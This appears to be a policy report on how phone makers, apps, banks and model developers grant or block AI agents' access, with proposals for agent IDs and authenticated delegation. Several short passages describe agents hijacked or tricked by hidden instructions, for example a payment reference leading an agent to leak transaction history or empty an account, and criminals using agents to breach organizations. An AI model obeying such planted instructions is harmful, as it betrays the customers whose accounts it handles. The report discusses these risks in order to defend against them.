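Phone developers have also adapted. In July 2026, the Tencent-backed start-up StepFun presented a phone that works with Alipay, the ride-hailing service Didi, the delivery company Meituan and Trip.com through integrations agreed with those companies. When a reporter watched the phone order a coffee, it left the final confirmation to the user, according to City News Service's *Chinese Tech Firms Pitch AI Agents as the Future of Smartphones*.

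Nubia showed a successor to the Doubao phone, the NaviX Ultra, at the same event. Chinese technology media said it would seek cooperation with apps instead of accessing them without their permission, according to The Straits Times' *Pocket-size AI*. But ByteDance still includes simulated taps in the consumer version of its assistant, launched on 14 September, as part of a test feature that also uses tools that apps support, according to Global Times' *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*.

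These agreements help people whose phones are covered, but they favour developers with something to offer in return. ZTE is not among the five phone makers that Chang names. A small developer without a phone of its own would have to persuade a manufacturer to give it deep access and then negotiate with each app's owner.

### Chinese rules and proposals

Chinese regulators did not immediately settle the dispute. Reports in December 2025 said they had summoned ByteDance's executives, but a source familiar with the matter denied this to TechNode (*ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone*, 2025). Industry contacts told Sacks that regulators wanted to watch how people used the phone before deciding what to do. As of March 2026, Sacks found no rule that stopped other phone makers from giving agents the same permission as Doubao.

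A financial technology industry alliance published recommendations on how financial companies should use agents and process data. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University proposed standards, possibly mandatory, under which an agent would stop and return control to the user before a payment or other risky step. Other proposals would keep chat logs and photos on the phone, or use competition law to stop Doubao from directing shoppers to ByteDance's own shop.

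Rules about one permission would not be enough, because agents can also use accessibility services, which phone makers provide for people who have difficulty using a screen. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute tested six Chinese phones with AI agents and found that these services let the agents read private content and operate apps without notifying the user. Some phones left the access on after an agent had ordered a ride. A ban on accessibility services for all agents would solve that problem but would harm disabled people who could benefit from an agent.

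### Refusal at one layer after another

Google used its control of the operating system to keep rival assistants out of other apps. ZTE opened its operating system to Doubao, but the apps then blocked the agent. An agent that has to work in another app needs access to both the operating system and the app, and the EU order deals mainly with the operating system.

| How the assistant uses another app | What Google must do | What the app's owner can still do |
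|---|---|---|
| Searches data stored on the phone | Give certified rivals the same access as Gemini | Decide which data to share |
| Asks the app to perform a task | Open the system that passes on the request | Decide which tasks to offer |
| Operates the app's screen | Open screen automation to certified rivals | Try to detect and block the assistant |

Google has to make several of its own apps available, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Messages. The order does not require the ticket seller in Brussels to make its app available. If the seller does not offer "buy a ticket" as a task, the assistant can try screen automation. The Commission mentions the user's consent to this, but not the app's. The seller might then log the user out, as WeChat did. Whether the seller can recognize the assistant will depend partly on how Google builds the feature.

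The user could object that she has given her assistant permission, but the seller could reply, as Amazon did to Perplexity, that the assistant also needs the seller's permission. Competition law might help, as it did with WhatsApp, if the app belongs to a dominant company, but most ticket sellers and banks are not dominant.

Access to the apps does not guarantee access to the operating system either. WeChat's agreement covers assistants that phone makers build into their devices, so it does not help an independent assistant on the same phone. An agent with access to both the operating system and the ticket app can still fail to complete a purchase. If the user's bank tells her to switch the assistant off before she approves the payment, as the two Chinese banks did, she has to finish the purchase herself.

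## Bank data: who may fetch it for a customer, and at what price

An agent may need to check that its user can afford a train ticket before buying it, and only her bank can supply her balance. In the United States, a 2024 federal rule would have required most large banks to share such data for free with companies their customers authorized. A court has blocked the rule, and the regulator is rewriting it. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, has meanwhile begun charging for the data, and it refuses to let outside AI agents log in to customers' accounts.

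### Copying the screen and using the bank's API

The older way to fetch bank data is screen scraping. An app asks the customer for her bank username and password, logs in as her and copies the data, as American Banker's *JPMorgan's clampdown on data puts Silicon Valley apps on alert* explains. Banks said these visits often made up more than half the traffic on their websites. When banks objected, some apps disguised their network addresses.

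Most app developers cannot afford to build a connection to every bank, so they pay an intermediary called a data aggregator. Plaid, one of the biggest, links more than 7,000 companies to over 12,000 financial institutions, according to a September 2025 press release from JPMorganChase and Plaid. Aggregators once relied on screen scraping too, but many large banks now offer them an API that uses OAuth. The customer logs in on her bank's own page and chooses which accounts to share. The aggregator receives a token, which it can use to fetch her data repeatedly for the app.

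| | Password and screen scraping | API through an aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank sees | A login that looks like the customer's | The aggregator's token, usually with the name of the app |
| What the app can reach | Everything the customer can see | The accounts and data she chose |
| Whether the app can move money | Yes, unless the bank demands a further check | Not through the data API itself |
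| How to cut off one app | Change the password, which cuts off every app that uses it | Cancel that app's access |

JPMorgan Chase says Chase customers can see which apps are linked to their accounts and cancel any app's access. Cancelling stops new requests but doesn't erase what the app has already copied.

An app with read-only access may still be able to start payments. If the data includes the account details needed to collect money from the account, the app can read them through the API and then use the ordinary banking network to start a payment.

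### Section 1033 and the 2024 rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to the information that financial companies hold about their accounts. A company must provide it on request in a usable electronic form. The Act defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the detailed rules, relied on those words to extend the right to apps.

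The CFPB issued its rule in October 2024. It covers transactions, balances, upcoming bills, basic account details and the information needed to start a payment (Reg Report's *Final rule mandates no charge for transferring personal financial data* (2024)). It applies to credit cards and Regulation E accounts, which are mainly checking and savings accounts (Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* (2026)). Institutions with $850 million or less in assets are exempt. The largest banks had to comply by 1 April 2026 and the smallest covered ones by 1 April 2030.

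To become an "authorized third party", a company must tell the customer what data it wants and why, promise to obey the rule's limits, and get her signed consent. The main limits are:

- Purpose: the company may collect, use and keep only what is reasonably necessary for the service she requested. Targeted advertising, selling her other products and selling her data do not count as part of that service.
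- Duration: an authorization lasts at most a year. If she doesn't renew it, the company must stop collecting data, and may keep the old data only if the service still requires it.
- Withdrawal: she must be able to cancel as easily as she signed up.

A budgeting app could read a customer's transactions to sort her spending, but could not use them to sell her a loan unless she had asked for loan offers as a separate service.

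Banks must provide a free API for third parties and may not unreasonably limit how often a third party requests data. They can refuse a third party access on reasonable security grounds. Third parties may not use a customer's password to access the API, because the CFPB wanted to replace screen scraping.

### The lawsuit and the rewrite

Forcht Bank and two trade groups challenged the rule in a federal court in Kentucky on the day the CFPB issued it. The banking industry argues, as the Consumer Bankers Association did in a later submission, that the CFPB went beyond what Congress authorized and created security risks. After the change of administration in 2025, the CFPB sided with the banks and asked the court to strike down its own rule.

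The CFPB reversed course on 29 July 2025, asking the court to pause the case while the bureau revised the rule. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025) suggests that aggregators and app companies persuaded it to do so after banks announced plans to charge them. The CFPB's notice the following month, *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), sought comments on four issues: who can act as a customer's "representative", whether banks may charge fees, data security, and privacy.

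The court then barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule, finding that it probably exceeded the CFPB's powers and was arbitrary. An appeal is on hold. The rule is still in the federal code, but the April 2026 deadline passed without effect.

In December 2025, reports suggested that the CFPB might issue a replacement rule without asking for public comment. It later returned to the normal process, according to Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite*. In June 2026, the law firm Ballard Spahr reported that the CFPB was considering a compromise in which banks would answer a certain number of requests for free and could charge for the rest (PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*). The CFPB sent a proposal to the White House for review in August (Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal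 To OIRA For Review* (2026)), but still had not published the text in late October, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

Publication would only start a new round of comments and probably another lawsuit. Some states are considering their own rules. For now, no federal rule prevents a bank from charging for customer data, although the app companies argue that the Dodd-Frank Act itself does.

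### What JPMorgan charges

JPMorgan sent price sheets to aggregators in July 2025. The fees would have totaled hundreds of millions of dollars and were higher for companies that focus on payments, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025).

JPMorgan based its case partly on an internal memo that CNBC obtained. According to the memo, aggregators made 1.89 billion requests in June 2025. Customers had initiated only 13% of these for transactions, and 6% of Plaid's (Finextra's *Plaid to pay JPMorgan for access to customer data*). An employee complained in the memo that aggregators fetched data several times a day even when the customer was not using the app (Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025)).

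These are the bank's own figures. The 13% covers only requests that a customer started at that moment. Many of the other requests, about 1.64 billion in all, may have served something a customer had signed up for, such as a low-balance warning, so the figure doesn't show how many requests were useless.

Later in 2025 Kate Prochaska, a managing director at JPMorgan, said that monthly requests had doubled from one billion in 2023 to two billion, while the number of apps had grown from 5,000 to 11,000, according to Payments Dive. On those numbers, the growth came from the increase in apps, since average monthly requests per app fell from 200,000 in 2023 to about 182,000 in 2025.

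JPMorgan and Plaid announced in September 2025 that they had renewed their data agreement with a "pricing structure". They did not disclose the price but said the deal would not change what Plaid's existing customers pay. By November JPMorgan had similar deals with Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan secures deals with fintech aggregators over fees to access data* (2025). Together the new contracts cover more than 95% of the data requests on JPMorgan's systems (MortgagePoint's *JPMorgan Chase, Fintechs Agree on Data Payments* (2025)).

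Plaid negotiated its own terms with JPMorgan, and a JPMorgan spokesman said, "The free market worked." But by then the CFPB no longer supported the ban on fees, and only Chase could give Plaid its customers' data through an API.

### Whether banks should charge

JPMorgan argues that aggregators should pay because they put a heavy load on its systems and take more data than they need. Prochaska said some aggregators collected up to 50% more data than their apps required, and that companies became "more judicious" once JPMorgan announced it would charge. An executive at another bank, PNC, told the CFPB that companies with free and unlimited access have little reason to limit how much data they fetch or how long they keep it.

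JPMorgan charges for each request, which would affect AI agents according to how often they check an account. At an invented price of one cent, an agent watching one account would cost its developer:

| How often the agent checks | Requests a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 365 | $3.65 |
| Every hour | 8,760 | $87.60 |
| Every 15 minutes | 35,040 | $350.40 |

A developer facing these costs would probably check the balance only once a day unless the user needed more. A bank could get much the same result with a rate limit. It could also notify the agent when the balance changes, so the agent wouldn't need to keep checking.

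The app companies reply that customers have a right to their own data. Their trade body, the Financial Technology Association (FTA), calls access fees anti-competitive and says the law already prohibits them, according to Banking Dive. Angelena Bradfield, its head of policy, told the panel where Prochaska spoke that data sharing had developed without fees. She added that customers themselves cause some of the traffic by opening their apps often.

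Start-ups said the fees in the July price sheets were too high. One told Fortune that it would owe more than it had earned in its ten years, and another said small companies could no longer serve Chase customers. A fee that high would in effect be a ban, much as the European Commission found with Meta's charge for messages on WhatsApp. But these were JPMorgan's opening prices, and nobody outside the deals knows how much it lowered them.

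The stronger objection is that the cost of running the API does not explain the higher price for payments companies, since a request for an account number costs the bank about the same whoever makes it. Payments straight from a bank account compete with credit cards, a large business for JPMorgan. The bank could answer that payments companies expose it to more fraud, but that would justify a charge tied to fraud losses rather than to data requests.

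Fees could also undermine the security argument for APIs. If an API costs money and screen scraping is free, some developers will go back to asking customers for their passwords. To charge effectively, a bank must therefore also block apps and agents that log in as the customer.

### AI agents with a customer's password

Banks began announcing such blocks against AI agents in October 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched its assistant Muse. National Law Review lists four companies:

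| Company | What it announced | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | No outside agents acting inside customer accounts | Reading data through an aggregator such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | No outside agents logging in or making transactions | Reading limited data through certain providers |
| Charles Schwab | A block on unauthorized agents that try to move money | Reading data, through connections it is still developing |
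| Wells Fargo | New terms that put the risk on the customer | Use of agents, which it can end at any time |

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that admitting just any outside agent was too risky and warned of "rogue agents" (Hong, 2026, *You don't want rogue agents*). Hong also describes a campaign in which criminals allegedly used three AI agents to breach at least 27 organizations and steal card records. That campaign is weak evidence about Muse, because criminals can use agents without a bank's approval. A better argument, which Chinese banks also made against Doubao, is that a bank cannot distinguish an outside agent from the customer.

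The banks also have deposits to protect. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $10,000 therefore earns about $10 a year in checking, compared with $330 to $500 elsewhere. An agent could move her spare cash to one of these alternatives every night, and National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

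The banks' policy therefore lets an agent give advice but not act on it. Muse can read a customer's balances and transactions through Plaid and point out that she is missing out on interest, but she has to move the money herself. This is inconvenient, but it also prevents an agent tricked by a hidden instruction from emptying her account.

JPMorgan is preparing for customers who share their passwords with agents anyway. From January 2027, its terms will treat everything an agent does with a customer's access as the customer's own instruction. Wells Fargo's new terms are similar. If an agent pays the wrong person, both banks will say the customer authorized the payment. Regulators have indicated that the law on this may need clarifying.

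### Who counts as a "representative"

An agent that only reads data still needs a legal basis if the bank objects. Suppose a Chase customer tells an AI agent in January, "Warn me if I might not have enough for the rent." The agent fetches her balance through Plaid at six every morning. She doesn't request each check, and for most of the month she hears nothing from the agent.

The software itself cannot be her representative, because "agent" in the Dodd-Frank Act refers to a person or company that acts for someone else. The candidate is therefore the software's developer. The CFPB's 2024 rule would accept the developer if it followed the authorization steps. The daily readings would be lawful because a rent warning requires them, and one consent would cover them for up to a year. All 365 readings would probably fall outside the 13% in JPMorgan's statistics.

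A bank could object that the Act gives a right to data "upon request" and that the customer made no request on most of those mornings. The objection is weak here because she gave a standing instruction with a clear purpose. It would be stronger if the agent kept reading her balance after she had moved out and stopped paying rent.

Under a narrower reading, a representative would have to owe the customer fiduciary duties, meaning a legal obligation to put her interests first. Most app developers accept no such duty, and many disclaim responsibility in their terms. They would lose the legal right to fetch her data, although a bank could still give them access under a contract and set the price. The customer could download the data herself and upload it to the agent, but she would have to do so every day to get a daily warning, which would make the warning of little use.

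The narrower reading has one attraction for AI agents. An agent that watches someone's balance is well placed to recommend a savings account, but its developer may earn a commission from only some banks. The 2024 rule would stop the developer from using the rent data to sell her other products. If she had asked for savings advice, though, a fiduciary duty would require the developer to recommend the best account, and the rule would not.

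Vague instructions are harder to handle under either reading. If the customer says "look after my money", almost any data could be reasonably necessary, so the limit on purpose restricts very little. The CFPB could require developers to translate such an instruction into specific tasks that the customer approves. It could also require an agent to show her what it has read, so that she notices when a task is no longer needed.

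### Access by licence in the European Union

In the EU, a company needs a regulator's approval to fetch a customer's bank data. The second Payment Services Directive, in force since 2018 and now being replaced, gives customers a right to use outside services with their payment accounts. A company that only reads account data must register with a national regulator, while one that starts payments needs a fuller licence. Either can then operate across the EU.

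If the customer consents, the bank must give a registered company access to the customer's data, and it may not insist on a contract first. The bank therefore has no opportunity to demand the kind of fee that Plaid agreed to pay, though it can charge for data beyond what the law requires. It can refuse a company only for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorized access, and it must report those reasons to the regulator.

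Under the EU's technical standards, a registered company may fetch the data whenever the customer asks for it, and up to four times a day when she doesn't. More frequent unrequested checks need the agreement of both the customer and the bank. The rent agent's one reading each morning is within the limit.

Consent shows that the customer wants the service, but she cannot inspect the company's security or tell whether it could compensate her after a breach. Before registering a company, the regulator therefore reviews its security arrangements, and the company must hold insurance or a similar guarantee. The registered company uses a digital certificate to identify itself to the bank when it requests data. If the company misbehaves, the regulator can withdraw its registration and end its right of access at every bank at once, whereas a customer who cancels her consent protects only herself.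 In the United States, the 2024 rule would have let companies certify their own compliance, which partly explains why a PNC executive complained that "unregulated entities" were storing customers' data.

Registration takes time and money, so small developers often fetch data through a company that is already registered, much as American developers use Plaid. Registration also gives the bank less say over its competitors, because a public regulator decides which companies qualify. Under the EU's Android order, by contrast, Google may certify the assistants that compete with Gemini.

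The licence covers the company and its procedures, and regulators designed it before AI agents could act on what they read. A registered developer's agent could still follow a hidden instruction in a payment reference and send the customer's transaction history to a stranger. Some banks limit this risk by restricting what agents can do. Hong reports that when the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026, it let them prepare trades for customers to approve but not make payments or withdraw money.

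## Model access: when the developer of the model cuts off the agent

The company that supplies an agent's AI model can stop the agent from working anywhere, whereas a bank can only keep it out of the bank's own accounts. In August 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought, but it reversed that decision in December. Anthropic had earlier restricted access for another coding tool, Windsurf, and for the agent software OpenClaw.

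### Renting a model by the request

Most agents use closed models, which run only on computers that the model's developer or its cloud partners control. The agent's software, often called a harness, reaches the model through an API. It requests each action from the model, carries it out and sends back the result, in much the same cycle as Perplexity's Comet. Every request includes a key that identifies the account to bill. It usually also includes all the earlier steps, because the model keeps no memory between requests.

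The model's developer charges for every token (word fragment) sent and received, so a long task costs more with each step. Suppose a task takes 20 steps. The first request has 5,000 tokens, each later request is 2,000 tokens longer than the last, and the model writes 500 tokens at each step. The harness then sends 480,000 tokens and receives 10,000. The costs below use OpenAI's prices as listed in TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

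| Model | Price per million tokens sent / received | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $1.25 / $10.00 | $0.70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, its recommended replacement | $2.00 / $10.00 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 / $2.00 | $0.14 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, its recommended replacement | $1.00 / $5.00 | $0.53 |

Discounts for repeated text can reduce these costs considerably. GPT-6.2 Sol charges only $0.10 per million tokens for text it has recently processed.

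The replacements matter to agent developers because OpenAI is retiring the older models. It gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and several others from its API on 11 December 2026. An agent that still calls GPT-5 after that date gets an error. Versions that customers have trained further stop working on the same day. Changing the model's name in the code often fixes the problem, but some settings differ, and the developer has to test the agent again.

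Google planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). An agent built on the old model would keep running, but its answers, speed and cost could change even if its developer changed nothing.

Retiring a model affects all of its customers. The developer can also single out one customer by lowering its rate limit, changing its terms or cancelling its API key.

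### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor helps programmers write and review code, and became popular partly because it let them choose between models from several companies. In June 2026, SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted to compete with coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The purchase closed on 14 August.

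Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's contract on 12 November. It gave its reasons in OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*:

- Past breaches: OpenAI said Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company. It also said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on the output of another.
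- Future models: OpenAI said it had "a new level of accountability" for the use of Astra, a forthcoming model with unusually strong cyber capabilities.
- Timing: a change of owner gave OpenAI only a limited period in which to cancel. If it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it could have lost that right.

OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. During that time, Cursor would keep access to existing models but get no new ones. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) adds that Cursor could choose an earlier end date.

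Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the companies were talking. He said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026).

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) describes three ways around the cutoff for Cursor's users. They could install OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor, switch to another company's model, or enter their own OpenAI API key and pay OpenAI directly. A personal key would work for chat and for agent tasks in the editor, but not for autocomplete, automations or agents that run in the cloud. A programmer who left a cloud agent working overnight would therefore have to choose a different model for it.

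### The reversal

The cutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

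OpenAI said the agreement strengthens protections on how customers use its models and their outputs, and credited "important technical progress" by both teams. Restrictions on outputs would address distillation, but neither company has explained what the restrictions are or how OpenAI will check compliance. The companies also did not disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

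Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses about the commercial reasons for the deal. OpenAI may want more revenue before it sells shares to the public, and SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI. Neither guess has been confirmed.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

A year earlier, Anthropic had cut off a coding tool over a change of owner, with much less warning. In spring 2025 OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the tool, Windsurf, which let users choose between several models, including Anthropic's Claude. In early June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given the company less than five days' notice that it would withdraw nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Windsurf had to find other suppliers of the same models, and told users they could use the newer Claude 4 with their own Anthropic API keys.

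Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve what it had for customers it expected to work with for a long time.

Windsurf's users lost direct access to Claude because OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, but the purchase fell through. Another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July 2025, and Anthropic restored the access.

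### Outside agents on a consumer subscription

The dispute over OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on Claude, was about the price of access. Many users had connected it to a monthly Claude subscription, which cost far less than paying for each request. Anthropic stopped allowing this on 4 April 2026. It told subscribers by email that outside harnesses would "draw from extra usage instead of from your subscription", according to InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026).

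The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, an increase that would raise a $20 monthly bill to $1,000. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

Fixed-price subscriptions rely on most people using them lightly. A person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). In May Anthropic announced that it would again support outside agents on paid plans, but with a separate monthly credit, and subscribers complained about this too.

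On 15 June Anthropic paused its May plan. Its notice, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), said that "for now" use through third-party apps still counted towards a subscription's ordinary limits. The notice did not name OpenClaw or mention the April restriction. In October Anthropic added monthly API credits to some plans and left those limits unchanged. A developer whose business relied on cheap subscription access would have had to revise its prices in April, plan another revision in May and drop that plan in June.

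### Competition, cost and security

In all three cases, the restriction also favoured a coding agent sold by the model's developer. The conditions for regaining access are better evidence of the motive than the public statements.

Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude soon after Windsurf was sold to Cognition instead of OpenAI, which suggests that it had cut off access because of competition with OpenAI. Kaplan barely hid this motive. Anthropic's shortage of computing power was probably real, but it does not explain why access returned so soon after the sale.

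Cost explains the OpenClaw restriction better, because anyone could keep using Claude through OpenClaw by paying for the usage. Axios notes that Anthropic was struggling to find enough computing power for its many coding customers. But the restriction still affected competition. Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, stayed within the subscription, so an outside agent became more expensive to use even when it ran on the same model. Meta's fee for rival assistants on WhatsApp had a similar effect.

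Cursor's case is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's security argument has some support, since xAI had already broken OpenAI's terms and Cursor's traffic would give SpaceX a large supply of model outputs. OpenAI also withheld its newest models immediately. But it was willing to let programmers use its models in Cursor with their own keys, and those outputs would still have appeared in SpaceX's editor. OpenAI could reply that it can cancel one programmer's key more easily than a contract that covers all of Cursor's users.

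IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described the withdrawal as turning model access into "a competitive instrument" that strengthened Codex. The December agreement could mean that OpenAI obtained the safeguards it wanted, or that it used the threat of a cutoff to negotiate a better deal. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the terms.

Competition law offers less help here than it did with WhatsApp, because several companies sell strong models and a court might not find any of them dominant.

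### Conditions tied to safety

Model developers also refuse or limit customers for reasons that have little to do with rivalry. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organizations to be verified before they can use some of its most advanced models through the API. Someone in the organization must present a government identity document from a country that OpenAI serves, and each document can verify only one organization every 90 days. This makes it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name, because a new passport is much harder to obtain than a new domain name.

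Limits by country depend on where a customer is located and who owns it. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions. It said some companies from those regions had been getting access through subsidiaries in other countries.

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted users more help with security work. An engineer who has to repair a program and a thief can use the same words to ask for help finding a weakness in it. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply for a whole team.

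| Condition | What the model's developer checks | What remains unknown | What a refused customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified organization | One person's identity document | What the organization's agent will do | Use models that need no verification |
| Country limit | Location and majority ownership | Whether an approved customer resells access | Use another company's model |
| Trusted cyber access | The identity of the person or employer | Whether the user has permission to test a particular system | Use the ordinary model, which refuses more cyber requests |

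These checks make it easier to hold someone responsible afterwards and harder for a banned customer to return, but they do not establish what a customer intends.

Some customers have evaded the checks on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in order to train their own models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary customers' accounts. The figures are Anthropic's own and cover only what it detected.

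### Switching to another model

An agent developer that loses one closed model will usually try another company's first. Cursor could have kept operating without OpenAI's models because 95% of its traffic already went to other models. An agent built around a single model would be in a much worse position. A refusal by one company therefore has a limited effect unless its competitors refuse the same customer.

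If they all refuse, the developer can turn to an open-weight model. Its creator publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model, and the creator cannot recall the copies. Cursor has already partly done this by building its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

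How much capability an agent loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far those models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated in October 2025 that the gap averaged about three months. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The two estimates are compatible because the first counts open-weight models from any country, including those Meta released when it led the field. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the January figure is a useful guide to how far the models an agent developer can download trail the frontier. But both estimates predate Astra, and the gap may have changed since.

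On these estimates, a developer cut off in December 2026 could fall back on models roughly as capable as the best closed models were between May and September. That may make no noticeable difference for an agent that books trains or sorts invoices. A coding tool marketed as having the best model would lose customers and stay behind for as long as the cutoff lasted.

The same gap limits how much refusing access can improve safety. If a closed model acquires a dangerous cyber skill, vetting its users delays wider access to that skill until an open-weight model catches up, perhaps three to seven months later. Defenders can use those months to fix the weaknesses the model finds. However, that estimate is an average across benchmarks and may not hold for any one skill. Open-weight models could take much longer to match a closed model at finding and exploiting weaknesses.

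Running an open-weight model also creates new dependencies. The largest models need expensive hardware, so a small developer will probably rent it from a cloud company, which has its own terms and can also refuse customers. Politics can also narrow the choice of models. UA.News reports that Cursor told two US House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. The committees concluded that the United States had no open model that could compete with the Chinese ones on price and performance, and recommended a national programme to develop one.

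## Proposals to make access depend on identification and registration

In the cases described so far, each service set conditions on access for its own reasons, and courts or regulators sometimes changed them. Several researchers propose using such conditions to trace AI agents and keep out dangerous ones. A service would ask an agent for an identifier, proof of its user's permission or an entry in a register before dealing with it. Most of these schemes are only proposals or prototypes.

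### An identifier for each running agent

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. Two instances of the same assistant can behave very differently if, for example, an attacker has hijacked one of them. With instance IDs, a service can block only the hijacked instance instead of shutting out everyone who uses the assistant.

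The ID contains an identifier, such as `railhelper:48213`, and information about the instance, which might include the system's documentation, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents the instance created. The company that runs the agent issues the ID and sends it with each request. The service has to check that nobody altered the ID on the way, that the named company issued it, and that it belongs to this instance. These checks do not show whether the information in the ID is true.

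Chan and colleagues describe a user whose agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps on different companies' systems, to make scam calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID. Police follow the links from those IDs to the original agent and, with the help of the companies that ran the agents, to the user. They concede that police might also find the user through IP addresses, so the IDs might only save time. A scammer who runs the agents on his own computer could avoid IDs, unless the phone company requires one before it connects a call.

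The authors recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. They suggest that services admit agents without IDs but limit how many requests those agents can make. If an agent with an ID malfunctions, a service can block the ID and alert the company that runs the agent, which can shut the agent down.

In their 2025 paper on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues made IDs part of a larger scheme. They compare training an agent to training a driver, and infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. The infrastructure has three functions:

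| Function | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Connect actions and other information to an agent, its user or another party | Links to a legal identity, certificates, IDs |
| Interaction | Shape how agents deal with services, people and each other | Separate channels for agents, a way for a person to stop an action |
| Response | Detect harmful actions and repair the damage | Incident reports, ways to undo an action |

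An agent channel is a separate way for AI agents to access a service. If a malicious message starts spreading from agent to agent, the service can close the channel while people keep using the ordinary interface. Chan and colleagues thought such channels would help agents, which had trouble with pages made for people, but warned that this advantage might not last. It has already shrunk because assistants such as Comet and Doubao can operate ordinary pages and apps.

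### Authenticated delegation

An agent's ID does not show that its user asked for a particular purchase. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding that proof to OAuth and its extension OpenID Connect, which lets a company such as Google confirm a user's identity to other sites. On the train errand, it would work like this:

1. The user logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, which signs a token about her.
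2. She registers her agent with the provider, and a second token describes the agent.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, such as buy one ticket for up to £80.
4. The agent presents these tokens to the ticket seller.
5. The seller verifies them and holds the agent to her limits.

The delegation token has an expiry time or an address where the seller can check whether the user has cancelled it. The seller has to trust the identity provider and build software that can interpret the limits.

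South and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's access to resources, such as accounts or folders, because ordinary software can enforce these limits even if someone has tricked the agent. An AI model could translate the user's plain instructions into these limits for her to approve, but it might make mistakes that she doesn't notice.

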